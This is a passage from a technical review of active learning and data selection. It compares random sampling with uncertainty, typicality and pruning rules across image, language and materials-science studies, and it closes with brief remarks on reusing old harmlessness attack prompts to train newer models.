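| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
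| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 200 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 8,000 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 30,000 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 80.8 |

The CIFAR-10 results reversed at larger budgets, as predicted. Least confidence was 2.1 points behind random sampling at 200 labels and 0.9 points ahead at 30,000, while TypiClust lost its early lead. The ImageNet results fit the prediction less well, since least confidence never beat random sampling there. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, beat random sampling by only a point at the largest budget.

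A team cannot find its own crossover from this table, so Hacohen and Weinshall developed SelectAL, a test that uses only the labels the team already has. It removes about 5% of the labelled images, either the most typical, the least typical or a random set, with equal numbers from each class, and trains a network on the rest in each case. If accuracy falls most without the typical images, the budget counts as small and the team labels typical images next. If it falls most without the atypical ones, the budget counts as large and the team picks the next images with a rule such as BADGE. If accuracy falls most after the random removal, the team picks the next batch at random.

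The rules that choose which images to remove must not use the labels. When Hacohen and Weinshall chose the images with BADGE, removing them always reduced accuracy less than removing random images, so no crossover appeared.

In two experiments of ten rounds each, SelectAL chose typical images for three rounds, random images for one and BADGE for the rest. It matched or beat the better of the two specialised rules throughout, but it needed several extra training runs per round. Its test is also likely to be noisy when labels are scarce, because it measures accuracy on 1% of the labelled data at a time. With 100 labels, that is a single image, so the test needs many repetitions.

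### Pruning a labelled dataset

A similar reversal appears in data pruning, where every example already has a label and the aim is to train on fewer of them. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that learns from the labels of a "teacher" perceptron. Examples near the teacher's decision boundary count as hard. When the original dataset was small relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hardest examples did worse than keeping a random subset of the same size, and it was better to keep the easiest. When the original dataset was large, keeping the hardest did much better than random. Hard examples help to place the boundary exactly, which is useful only once easy examples have shown roughly where it lies.

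Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 and scored difficulty by the errors of briefly trained networks. The switch depends on the size of the original dataset as well as the share kept, so it is not quite the same as a switch in labelling budget. Pruning by these scores also saves no labelling, because computing the scores requires labels.

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analysed the reversal mathematically for a linear classifier trained with squared loss. With N input dimensions and far more than N examples, the best strategy keeps only about 2N examples, all very close to the boundary. For 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% with all the data and 0.23% with the best 80 examples. With far fewer examples than dimensions, the best strategy keeps the easiest 54%.

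Both results assume a difficulty score based on the true boundary, which is what the classifier is trying to learn. With an uninformative score and little data, keeping every example is best. Real scores fall between these two extremes. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that if the scoring model's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its original size brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, most of the scores they tried performed poorly, and even the best needed about 80% of the data to match training on all of it. Every score also made the classes less balanced, so they had to correct for this.

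*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) found the crossover on ImageNet too. The researchers trained a model on part of the dataset, then used it to label images and select which of them to train on. Keeping easy images worked better when the first model was trained on 160,000 examples, and keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million. However, a model trained on more data also produces better labels, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of data quantity.

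### Pretrained models

A pretrained model has already learned from a large dataset, so a budget that is small for an untrained network may be large for it. In one of Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained image model fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or exceeded the accuracy it reached with the whole dataset. That is far below the 30% at which *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning generally becomes unsuitable. Pretraining does not always remove the advantage of typical examples, though. TypiClust still performed best at small budgets when Hacohen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of self-supervised features.

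Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in language models in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They sorted mathematics problems into seven difficulty levels by the length of the worked solution, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on 1,000 to 128,000 problems from a single level. An intermediate level worked best for each number of problems, and the best level was harder when there were more problems. The pattern held with two other measures of difficulty, with a Llama model and with science questions. When they measured difficulty by how often a larger model failed, the best problems had failure rates below 25% at small budgets and 25–50% at large ones. The stronger Qwen model benefited from a wider range of difficulty.

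Liu and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the test error that adds two terms to the training error. The first is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of examples and K measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state. The second measures the mismatch between training and test problems. Quadrupling n halves the first term but does not change the second. Training on hard problems reduces the mismatch with a difficult test but probably requires a larger change to the model, so it helps only when n is large. The bound does not prove that harder problems increase K. Experiments on artificial arithmetic problems support the explanation. Models trained on easy problems got worse at hard ones, while models trained on too few hard problems got worse at every difficulty level.

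These experiments compare levels of difficulty, so they do not show that choosing the right level beats a random mixture. They also measure the amount of data by the number of problems rather than words. Hard problems have much longer solutions than easy ones, so training on the same number of them takes more compute.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) did include a random baseline. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets, using five different scores to pick the hardest examples. Random sampling was consistently competitive and often the best. Accuracy tended to be lower when a selection's mix of clusters differed more from the full dataset's, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Taking the hardest example from each cluster was no better than taking a random one.

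On a more varied collection of 50,000 training examples, two of the difficulty scores did much worse than random sampling at the smallest budget of 500 examples. Accuracy on a set of reasoning problems was 7.5% and 11.5% with those scores, compared with 47.4% with random sampling. Choosing one example from each cluster gave 48.6%. On a programming test, this cluster method was 4.7 points behind random sampling at 5% of the data but 2.7 points ahead at 25%.

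These results agree with the first half of the reversal, that hard examples can do harm when data is scarce. They give little support to the second half, that hard examples help when data is plentiful, since the hardest examples did not reliably beat random sampling at larger budgets either. Pandia and colleagues did not test keeping the easiest examples. *PPL-Factory* (2026) also finds that the best selection criterion for fine-tuning changes with the budget, and adjusts its criterion to match.

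Dohmatob and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition after training on 1,000 curated hard problems, and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000. The curated problems may also have differed from the rest in quality and variety, so the result does not show that difficulty made the difference. On the hardest competition questions, more data generally helped, with scores rising from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million.

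Reinforcement learning is a clearer exception to the rule that small budgets favour easy examples. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used GRPO, in which a language model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. Training on the 10% of problems that the original model failed most often gave gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy problems. When every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from, and this soon happens with easy problems. The same would be true if every attempt failed, so the useful problems are still those the model can sometimes solve.

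## Visual question answering: selecting questions the model cannot learn

Hacohen and colleagues' account of easy and hard regions leaves out unlearnable examples, which a given model cannot learn from because they are mislabelled, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Real pools contain such examples, and they may make up much of what a rule that favours hard examples selects. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found this in visual question answering, where a model has to answer a question about a picture.

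### Seven selection rules against random sampling

Karamcheti and colleagues simulated active learning on four datasets. VQA-2 had a pool of 400,000 questions written by people, with 3,130 possible answers, and GQA had a pool of 900,000 computer-generated questions. The other two were small subsets of VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, each with 4,000 to 5,000 questions and only 20 possible answers. They made these subsets to check whether the number of possible answers was the problem.

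The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a network pretrained on pictures and text. The paper counts random sampling among its eight active learning methods. The other seven were least confidence, two versions of entropy, BALD and three versions of the diversity rule, which measured distances between pictures, between questions or between both combined.

Seed sets ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%. No rule consistently beat random sampling. A cold start is an unlikely explanation on VQA-2, where even the smallest seed set had about 20,000 labels. On the sports questions, least confidence was slightly ahead of random sampling with one of the simpler networks, but the rules did worse than random sampling with LXMERT. On GQA, the rules matched random sampling or did slightly worse.

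On VQA-2, the selection rules did relatively better with a 50% seed set but still did not beat random sampling. There was little room for improvement, since labelling the other 200,000 questions raised accuracy by only 2%.

### Dataset maps

To find out what the rules were choosing, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, a technique from 2020. A model trains on the data for E epochs (passes through the whole dataset). After each epoch e, the team records p_e, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Each example then has two coordinates:

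confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability σ = √( (1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)² )

Three invented questions show the main regions of a map. The last column multiplies the two coordinates, which matters for the removal test below.

| Question | p_e over four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Learnt during training | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.274 | 0.137 |
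| Never learnt | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

Confidence here means the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer has low confidence on the map. Drawing the map therefore requires labels.

In the visual question answering datasets, 25–30% of examples had low confidence and low variability, like the third question. Labelling errors, which earlier work had blamed for such examples, were too rare here to explain so many. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at a random 100 of these examples from VQA-2 and GQA, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. In VQA-2, some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") and others required outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?"). In GQA, some were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects,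 and others needed several steps of reasoning.

These are collective outliers, examples that differ from most of the data but resemble one another. A group this large can use up batch after batch of labels, whereas an isolated outlier uses only one. Karamcheti and colleagues do not report how many learnable questions belong to the same groups, so their inspection does not show that reading text, for example, is what made a question unlearnable.

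### Why every score favoured the same questions

Karamcheti and colleagues grouped the questions each method chose by their confidence on the map and called those below 0.25 "impossible". Random sampling picked impossible questions in proportion to their share of the pool. The active learning rules picked a large proportion of them early and turned to easier questions only when the impossible ones were running out.

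Uncertainty sampling selected these questions because a model that cannot answer a question spreads its probability over many answers. If a question is learnable, labelling similar ones soon reduces the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty on these questions stayed high, so the rule kept selecting more of them.

BALD is designed to skip ambiguous examples, but it does little to filter out a question about a word on a car, because the answer is clear to a person. The committee members can disagree about such a question as they would about a learnable one, and new labels do not settle the disagreement. The diversity rule chose these questions because they were far from the labelled ones in the model's internal representation. The model never learnt to represent them well, so they still looked unfamiliar after people had labelled many of them.

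Suppose a random batch of 1,000 questions contains 280 that the model cannot learn and a targeted batch of the same size contains 600. The random batch then has 720 useful labels and the targeted batch has 400, so each useful label in the targeted batch would have to be worth 1.8 times as much to match the random batch. The required ratio may be higher if the targeted questions also cost more to label. Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that simulations assume every label costs the same, although examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

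### The removal test

If unlearnable questions caused the failure, active learning should recover without them. Karamcheti and colleagues ranked the examples in the pool by the product of confidence and variability, removed the lowest-scoring ones and ran active learning again. When they removed half the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as sample-efficient as random sampling. The gain was smaller when they removed 25% and smaller still at 10%.

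The effect grew as more questions were removed, which supports their explanation. But the ranking also removes easy questions. An easy question with a confidence of 0.99 and a variability of 0.002 has a product of 0.002, the same as the never-learnt question in the table. Unlearnable questions were 25–30% of the data, so they made up at most 50–60% of the half that was removed. Removing easy questions is unlikely to have produced the result, because it should, if anything, have helped random sampling, which would otherwise waste labels on them. But it does make the size of the effect hard to interpret.

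A more serious difficulty is that active learning also generally failed on the sports and food datasets, which contained far fewer unlearnable questions. Karamcheti and colleagues note that the selection rules still tended to pick the hardest questions available. So unlearnable questions probably explain much of the failure on the large datasets, but active learning can fail even when the pool contains few of them.

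The test was also useful for diagnosis but not as a practical selection method, because drawing the map required labels for every question in the pool. A team that already had those labels would not need to choose which questions to label.

### A replication in language inference

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on text. In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their pool had 60,000 examples, split equally among the datasets SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. They labeled 500 random examples, then 500 more in each of seven rounds, and repeated the experiment five times with the language model RoBERTa-large. They also tested on MNLI, a dataset that was not in the pool.

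Again, no rule consistently beat random sampling. They then removed the 25% of the pool with the lowest products and repeated the experiment. The table shows each rule's accuracy lead over random sampling, in percentage points, before and after the removal. The diversity rule chose the examples that a separate classifier could most easily tell apart from the labelled ones.

| Test set | Entropy | BALD | Diversity |
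|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 → 0.0 | +0.5 → +0.4 | 0.0 → −1.6 |
| ANLI | +0.5 → +0.8 | −1.8 → −0.9 | −0.6 → 0.0 |
| WANLI | −0.9 → −0.3 | −1.3 → +0.7 | +0.9 → +0.3 |
| MNLI | +1.2 → +3.6 | −0.1 → +1.6 | +2.2 → +0.4 |

Relative to random sampling, entropy improved on all four test sets and BALD improved on three, while the diversity rule mostly got worse. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs, so the recovery is much weaker than in visual question answering.

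In a second experiment, Snijders and colleagues tested the harm directly, without active learning, by training the model on 4,000 examples of chosen difficulty. Accuracy on SNLI was 85.0% with equal parts easy, medium and hard examples, and 79.1% when a quarter of the training set was impossible examples. With only hard and impossible examples, it was 33.6%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

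Hard examples that the model could learn sometimes helped. On ANLI, the most difficult test set, medium and hard examples gave 39.1%, against 36.9% for easy and medium ones. Snijders and colleagues conclude that training data should match the difficulty of the test, but their evidence for this is weak. They report that medium and hard examples averaged 54.5% on the two harder test sets, but their figures for the individual test sets average 51.3%, which is below the 52.6% for easy and medium examples.

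Removing impossible examples lowered accuracy on impossible test examples by 0.9 to 2.5 points, depending on the selection rule. A team training a model to handle rare failures may not want to accept that loss.

### Filtering without labels for the whole pool

Karamcheti and colleagues suggest two ways to make the diagnosis usable. A classifier could recognise questions outside the model's abilities, so that the model abstains from answering them and the selection rule ranks them lower. Or the team could redraw the map after every round, using only the labels it has so far, and train a classifier to predict which unlabelled examples are learnable.

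Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, tried the second idea on news articles and short questions. After each round, they divided the labelled examples into those the model got right in more than 20% of epochs and the rest. They trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, then labelled the 50 examples it was least sure about, hoping to find ones that were difficult but learnable. The method beat random sampling and was competitive with least confidence and entropy. But those two rules already beat random sampling on these datasets, so the experiment does not show that the filter helps where active learning otherwise fails. The classifier was also no better than chance for the first few rounds, because it had so few labels to learn from.

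Redrawing the map during training makes sense because the difficulty of an example changes. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) found that images a model misclassified at one stage of training had often been easier for it earlier. A list of unlearnable examples made at the start would therefore soon be out of date.

A team that already has a large labelled dataset can use it to filter a new pool. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) did this for models that detect security flaws in code. They mapped one half of a dataset and found 207 hard-to-learn functions. In each round on the other half, they used an ordinary selection rule to pick 125 functions, discarded the 25 most similar to the known hard ones, and labelled the rest. Across several models and datasets, the filter gave a statistically significant gain over the same rules unfiltered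 in six of ten comparisons. It beat random sampling in all ten. But the filter used thousands of labels from the first half that the other methods did not have.

Their study also shows why removal tests need a random control. Removing the 207 functions raised the F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, from 0.485 to 0.588. Removing 207 random functions raised it to 0.536, about half as much. Since 207 functions were about 2% of the training data, much of the gain from random removal is probably noise between training runs. Karamcheti and colleagues report no such control.

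Annotators' doubts can also help identify these questions. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used datasets in which ten people had answered each question and said how sure they were. Recent vision-language models learnt least from the questions with the most doubtful answers, and adding these to the other questions lowered accuracy. Accuracy here was adjusted to give less credit for answers that annotators doubted, and under the standard measure the differences were marginal. The paper's filter needs such annotations for a random 5% of the data. With Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-2, replacing the filter's selection steps with random sampling lowered the adjusted accuracy from 76.8% to 72.2%.

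When the labels exist and training time is the scarce resource, a held-out set can show what is worth learning. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, scored each example as

L(current model) − L(held-out model)

where L is the loss on the example and the held-out model is a second, often much smaller model trained on separate data. If an example has a loss of 0.1 under both models, the current model has already learnt it and it scores 0. A mislabelled example might have losses of 4.0 and 3.9 and score 0.1, because data from elsewhere does not help to predict a wrong label. One with losses of 2.0 and 0.3 scores 1.7, so the model trains on it first.

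On CIFAR-10 images with 10% of the labels randomised, final accuracy was 28% when training on the highest-loss examples, 85% when training in random order and 91% when selecting examples by this score. On a million clothing photographs from the web, training with the score took about 18 times fewer steps than training in random order. The score can't be used to choose which examples people should label, because calculating it requires the label of every candidate. Selecting by the score also yields fewer examples from rare classes than random sampling does, which would be a drawback in a search for rare failures.

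### Whether stronger models can learn the same examples

Whether a question is learnable depends on the model. The networks that Karamcheti and colleagues tested used image features built for recognising objects, which are poorly suited to reading text. Current vision-language models can read text in pictures, so questions that require it have probably become learnable. None of the newer studies repeats the removal test with such a model, but there is related evidence from language models.

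In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. They scored each pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained on the other half of the data, then trained on the pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters and after 81% for one with 14 billion, and training on the remaining, harder pairs reduced it. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that most were not mislabelled. The peaks come from curves fitted to noisy results for three model sizes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

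A more capable model cannot supply information that a question leaves out. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 real questions about pictures from Korean online forums. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, answered fewer than half correctly. Rewriting the questions to be explicit raised accuracy by 8 to 22 points across the models tested. Asking people to clarify such questions may be a better use of the budget than filtering them out.

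In reinforcement learning, a problem can stay unlearnable even when the model sometimes solves it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that small language models initially solved less than 10% of the time. In three settings, the model made some correct attempts at 17–30% of these problems during training but still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end. Showing the model more correct attempts did not make these problems learnable. The correct answers often came with faulty reasoning, and what the model learnt from other problems did not transfer to these. The unlearnable problems also did not resemble one another, unlike those in Karamcheti and colleagues' groups, so a filter based on similarity to known cases would probably miss them.

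Pikus and colleagues found that the hardest problems gave the largest gains, but *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), which used the same training method, found the opposite for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the three easiest of five levels of mathematics problems gave better results on level 4 than training on all five. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full set, so the gain did not come from using less data.

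Hard examples work better when a team has first checked their quality. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared training sets for translating specialist terms, all of the same size and passed by the same quality filters. Accuracy on the terms was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. An unfiltered random sample came within 1.3 points of the hard set because the source already contained many hard sentences.

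## Text classification: data selected by one model and used to train another

Models differ in which examples they can learn from, and so in which examples are worth labelling for them. Settles warned that data selected by one model may therefore be less useful to the model that replaces it. In 2018, Lowell and colleagues asked how reliably active learning beats random sampling when the same model selects the data and trains on it, and what happens when the data is later used to train a different model, called a successor model.

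### Every pairing of three classifiers

Lowell and colleagues used four collections of short texts. The first held film reviews and the second held customer reviews, and the classifiers had to label both kinds as positive or negative. The third held subjective and objective sentences, and the fourth, TREC, held questions on six kinds of subject.

Of the three classifiers, the support vector machine (SVM) used the words in a text but ignored their order. The convolutional network (CNN) used runs of three to five words, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) processed the text in order, in both directions.

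In each collection, 20% of the texts served as a test set and the rest as the pool. All three classifiers started from the same random seed set, then each selected more texts using entropy, committee disagreement or, for the two networks, BALD. Lowell and colleagues trained every classifier on every selection and on random samples of the same size. They ran the procedure ten times with different seed sets and averaged the results.

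The table shows accuracy on film reviews with entropy as the rule and 20% of the pool labelled, or about 1,700 sentences.

| Classifier trained | Random sample | SVM's selection | CNN's selection | LSTM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CNN | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| LSTM | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

The LSTM did slightly worse with its own selection than with a random sample. It lost 1.4 points with the CNN's selection and 2.1 with the SVM's. But the SVM gained from all three selections and did best with the CNN's, so data selected by another model is not always worse than a model's own selection.

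Across all the rules and collections, with 10% and 20% of the pool labelled, classifiers trained on their own selections beat random sampling in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). Classifiers trained on another model's selections did so in 48 of 128 (37.5%). These counts treat even a 0.1-point lead as a win, and they depend heavily on the collection. Classifiers trained on their own selections won all 16 comparisons on the subjectivity sentences, but 23 of 48 on the other three collections, about what chance would give.

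For 75% of the combinations of classifier, collection and training-set size, at least one rule beat random sampling. But a team has to pick one rule in advance, and the best rule varied. Comparing the rules first would require labeling a large random sample, which active learning is supposed to avoid. Lowell and colleagues also found that the seemingly minor choice of which pretrained word vectors the networks started from could change the results considerably.

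The largest drops in score were on the customer reviews, the smallest collection. The CNN scored 65.2% when trained on about 600 reviews selected by a committee of LSTMs, against 74.1% with a random sample. The LSTM also did worse with the selected reviews, scoring 65.4% against 68.0%. The seed set held only about 75 reviews, so the LSTMs were probably too poorly trained to select well. Data selected by a weak model can therefore hurt a stronger model trained on it later.

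Results were steadier in named entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Lowell and colleagues paired a neural network with a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical model, on two datasets. They selected the sentences the model was least confident about, adjusting for length to avoid favouring long sentences. Selected data beat random data in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points of F1 (a score that accounts for both missed names and false alarms), and tied in the other. On the larger dataset, with 20% of the pool labelled, the CRF scored 77.6 with random data, 79.1 with data it had selected itself and 78.7 with data the network had selected.

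One plausible reason is that many sentences contain few or no names, so random sampling means labeling many sentences that are of little use for training. The sentences that contain difficult names may be roughly the same even for very different models.

### Why another model's selection can do harm

An uncertainty score shows how close an example is to one model's decision boundary, but another model's boundary may lie elsewhere. For example, "The film is not bad, it is good" and "The film is not good, it is bad" contain the same words, so the SVM has to give them the same score. If that score is 0.5, both will be among the first sentences selected for labelling. An LSTM that already gives the first sentence a 0.99 probability of being positive would learn almost nothing from its label, while the sentences the LSTM is uncertain about may never be labelled.

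This explains why the selection might be useless to the LSTM, but not why it is worse than a random sample. The likely reason is sampling bias. A random sample preserves the usual mixture of sentences, whereas the SVM's selection distorts it without adding much that helps the LSTM.

Lowell and colleagues checked whether training on data selected by another model changed the networks' internal representations. They ranked the test texts by similarity after each kind of training, and the rankings correlated at about 0.96 or higher. The harm may therefore lie in where the networks put the final boundary between classes. But the networks also started from the same pretrained word vectors, which would keep the representations similar in any case.

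### Transfer between pretrained language models

SVMs and LSTMs have little in common, so they are a hard test of transfer. Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues studied pretrained transformers, the type of network that modern language models use, in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022). They separated the selecting model from the final model because people wait for the selecting model between rounds, so it should be small and fast, while the final model should be as accurate as possible.

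One of the small models was DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate the larger model BERT. When DistilBERT selected data for ELECTRA, a different transformer, ELECTRA did clearly worse than when it selected its own, both in named entity recognition and in sorting news articles by topic. Selecting with the full-size BERT caused a similar drop, so DistilBERT's small size did not cause the drop. When DistilBERT selected data for BERT, there was no drop. These comparisons are with a model's own selections, so a drop does not mean that random sampling would have done better.

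To explain the pattern, Tsvigun and colleagues trained several transformers on 1% of the news articles and compared the models' uncertainty on the rest. With one slight exception, each model's uncertainty scores correlated most strongly with those of its smaller or larger counterpart. Models that are uncertain about the same examples will select similar data.

Their remedy for unrelated models is to add training labels produced by BERT. DistilBERT selects the examples, people label them, and BERT trains on them. BERT then labels the rest of the pool, a filter removes the labels that look wrong, and ELECTRA trains on the human and machine labels together. This removed the drop in performance. Some of the improvement probably came from having more labels rather than from better selection, since the method also greatly helped older networks that learn poorly from small datasets. The method works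 only if the team still has the unlabelled pool and the labelling model is reasonably accurate.

*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) compares transferred data with random data. The experiments used BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on four text datasets, labelling 50 examples per round up to a total of 1,500. Each of the 72 transfers ran with 20 different seed sets. The table counts how often the successor did significantly better with transferred data than with random data, about the same, or significantly worse. The first column of results covers the whole learning curve, and the second leaves out the first ten rounds.

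| Rule | Better / same / worse, all rounds | Better / same / worse, after 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Diversity | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| BADGE | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| All | 40 / 15 / 17 | 56 / 11 / 5 |

When the same model selected the data and trained on it, it beat random selection over all rounds in 25 of 36 cases and did worse in 2. Transfer therefore reduced the benefit but usually did not reverse it. Results again varied widely by dataset. All 18 transfers succeeded on the subjectivity sentences, where Lowell and colleagues also had their best results. On TREC, 8 of 18 transfers did harm over the whole curve, but none did after 500 labels.

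Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy sampling covers the boundary one patch at a time, because the neighbours of an uncertain example are usually uncertain too. Two models may start on different patches and so select different examples at first, even if they eventually cover the same boundary. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, samples along the whole boundary in every round. Consistent with this explanation, transfers went better when the two models would have selected similar examples in a similar order. But the correlations were weak, with absolute values between 0.11 and 0.38, so most of the variation has some other cause.

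### How often targeting wins overall

Larger benchmarks that cover more than text give a better idea of the overall record. In *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, Yang and Loog (2016) tested nine selection rules on 44 datasets, which included medical records, handwritten digits and photographs. Each run started with two labelled examples, one from each class, and added one example at a time. They scored each rule by its average accuracy over the learning curve and repeated each experiment 20 times.

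Uncertainty sampling, one of the oldest and simplest rules, was the best overall. It did significantly better than random sampling on 33 datasets, about the same on 7 and significantly worse on 4. Its mean score was 0.810, against 0.796 for random sampling. Each of the other eight rules did significantly worse than random sampling on between 9 and 20 datasets. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one false loss in 44 tests, so the four losses of uncertainty sampling are probably not all due to chance.

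On an artificial dataset with four clusters, random sampling beat eight of the nine selection rules. When the first two labels came from the middle clusters, the rules selected only from those clusters and failed in the same way as the learner in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, compared 17 rules for selecting examples on 26 tabular datasets, using a nonlinear SVM. Uncertainty sampling had the highest average accuracy on 18 datasets, where it beat random sampling by 0.02 to 3.0 percentage points. Its lead may be larger at a small budget, because the averages include results up to the point where the whole pool is labelled and all rules have the same data. Ten of the 17 rules showed no significant overall advantage over random sampling.

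Lu and colleagues also ran a search that used the test answers to decide which examples to label. On a heart-disease dataset, it averaged 89.3%, against 81.6% for uncertainty sampling and 80.5% for random sampling. A practical selection rule can't use the test answers, but the gap shows that active learning's weak results do not come from a lack of useful examples in the pool.

Both benchmarks support uncertainty sampling as the best rule to try first. Yang and Loog asked whether any rule is safe on every dataset, while Lu and colleagues mainly asked which rule ranks highest. A 2021 benchmark had instead ranked uncertainty sampling below a rule that is itself learnt from data. Lu and colleagues traced this result to a mismatch between models. The 2021 benchmark had selected data with logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries, and used it to train an SVM that draws curved ones,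 so it had unintentionally tested transfer between models.

Uncertainty sampling worked better on 22 datasets when the model selecting the data matched the model trained on it. On the Banana dataset, which a straight line separates poorly, uncertainty sampling with mismatched models averaged 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random sampling.

Lowell and colleagues' results look worse than those of the benchmarks partly because they include less successful selection rules. When their classifiers trained on data they had selected themselves using entropy, they beat random sampling in 17 of 24 comparisons (71%). That is close to the 75% of datasets on which Yang and Loog found a significant gain, though the two studies counted wins differently. Uncertainty sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that uses the same simple model throughout, but the gain will usually be small, and the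 team will not know in advance whether its dataset will benefit.

### Uncertainty outside the training distribution

All of these tests drew the training pool and the test set from the same source. *When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder case in materials science, where a model must learn about a kind of input missing from its training data. Each new label in this field may require an expensive experiment or calculation.

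The researchers trained neural networks to predict the energy needed to form a material from its elements, using only compounds without fluorine. The average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on new compounds without fluorine and 1.091 on those with it, about 30 times as large. They then added fluorine compounds to the training data, choosing them at random or by uncertainty, and tested the networks on a separate fifth of the fluorine compounds. They ran each experiment five times.

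Random selection matched or beat uncertainty selection until the networks had trained on about 20% of the available fluorine compounds. With a second method of estimating uncertainty, this lasted until about 50%. For predicting the band gap, an electronic property, no version of uncertainty selection beat random selection on fluorine compounds. Two models based on decision trees gave similar results for formation energy, so the problem was not specific to neural networks.

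Compounds containing iron served as a comparison. The networks predicted their formation energy fairly well without training on any, with an error of 0.064. For these compounds, the differences between random and uncertainty selection were mostly within the variation between runs.

Dale and colleagues blame the uncertainty estimates. The main estimate was the spread of predictions from five networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. That data included no fluorine compounds, so the predictions could be close together and still wrong. For many of these compounds, the spread was much smaller than the actual error.

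Calibration, which adjusts uncertainty estimates to match observed errors, did not solve this. The team could calibrate only on familiar compounds, because measuring errors on fluorine compounds would have required the labels that active learning was supposed to choose. One of the two calibration methods multiplied every estimate by the same factor, which kept their order, so the rule still selected the same compounds. The other, a neural network, could change the order but brought no reliable gain.

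The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the study had no accurate uncertainty estimates as a control. Hacohen and colleagues' experiment with a fully trained network suggests that better estimates would not always help when labels are scarce. Like the networks with no fluorine in their training data, a safety filter applied to a new kind of attack may give wrong answers with high confidence, including on the attacks that the team most needs to label.

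### Attack data that outlives its target

Developers also reuse attack data for years. In their 2026 harmlessness experiments, Oh and colleagues trained much newer models, such as Qwen3, on prompts from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote some of those prompts to get harmful answers from the models of the time. A newer model may already handle many of them, and nobody wrote any of them to exploit that model's own weaknesses. The same mismatch may arise with the adversarially written data later used to train the language model ALBERT, and with attack prompts that a model generates.

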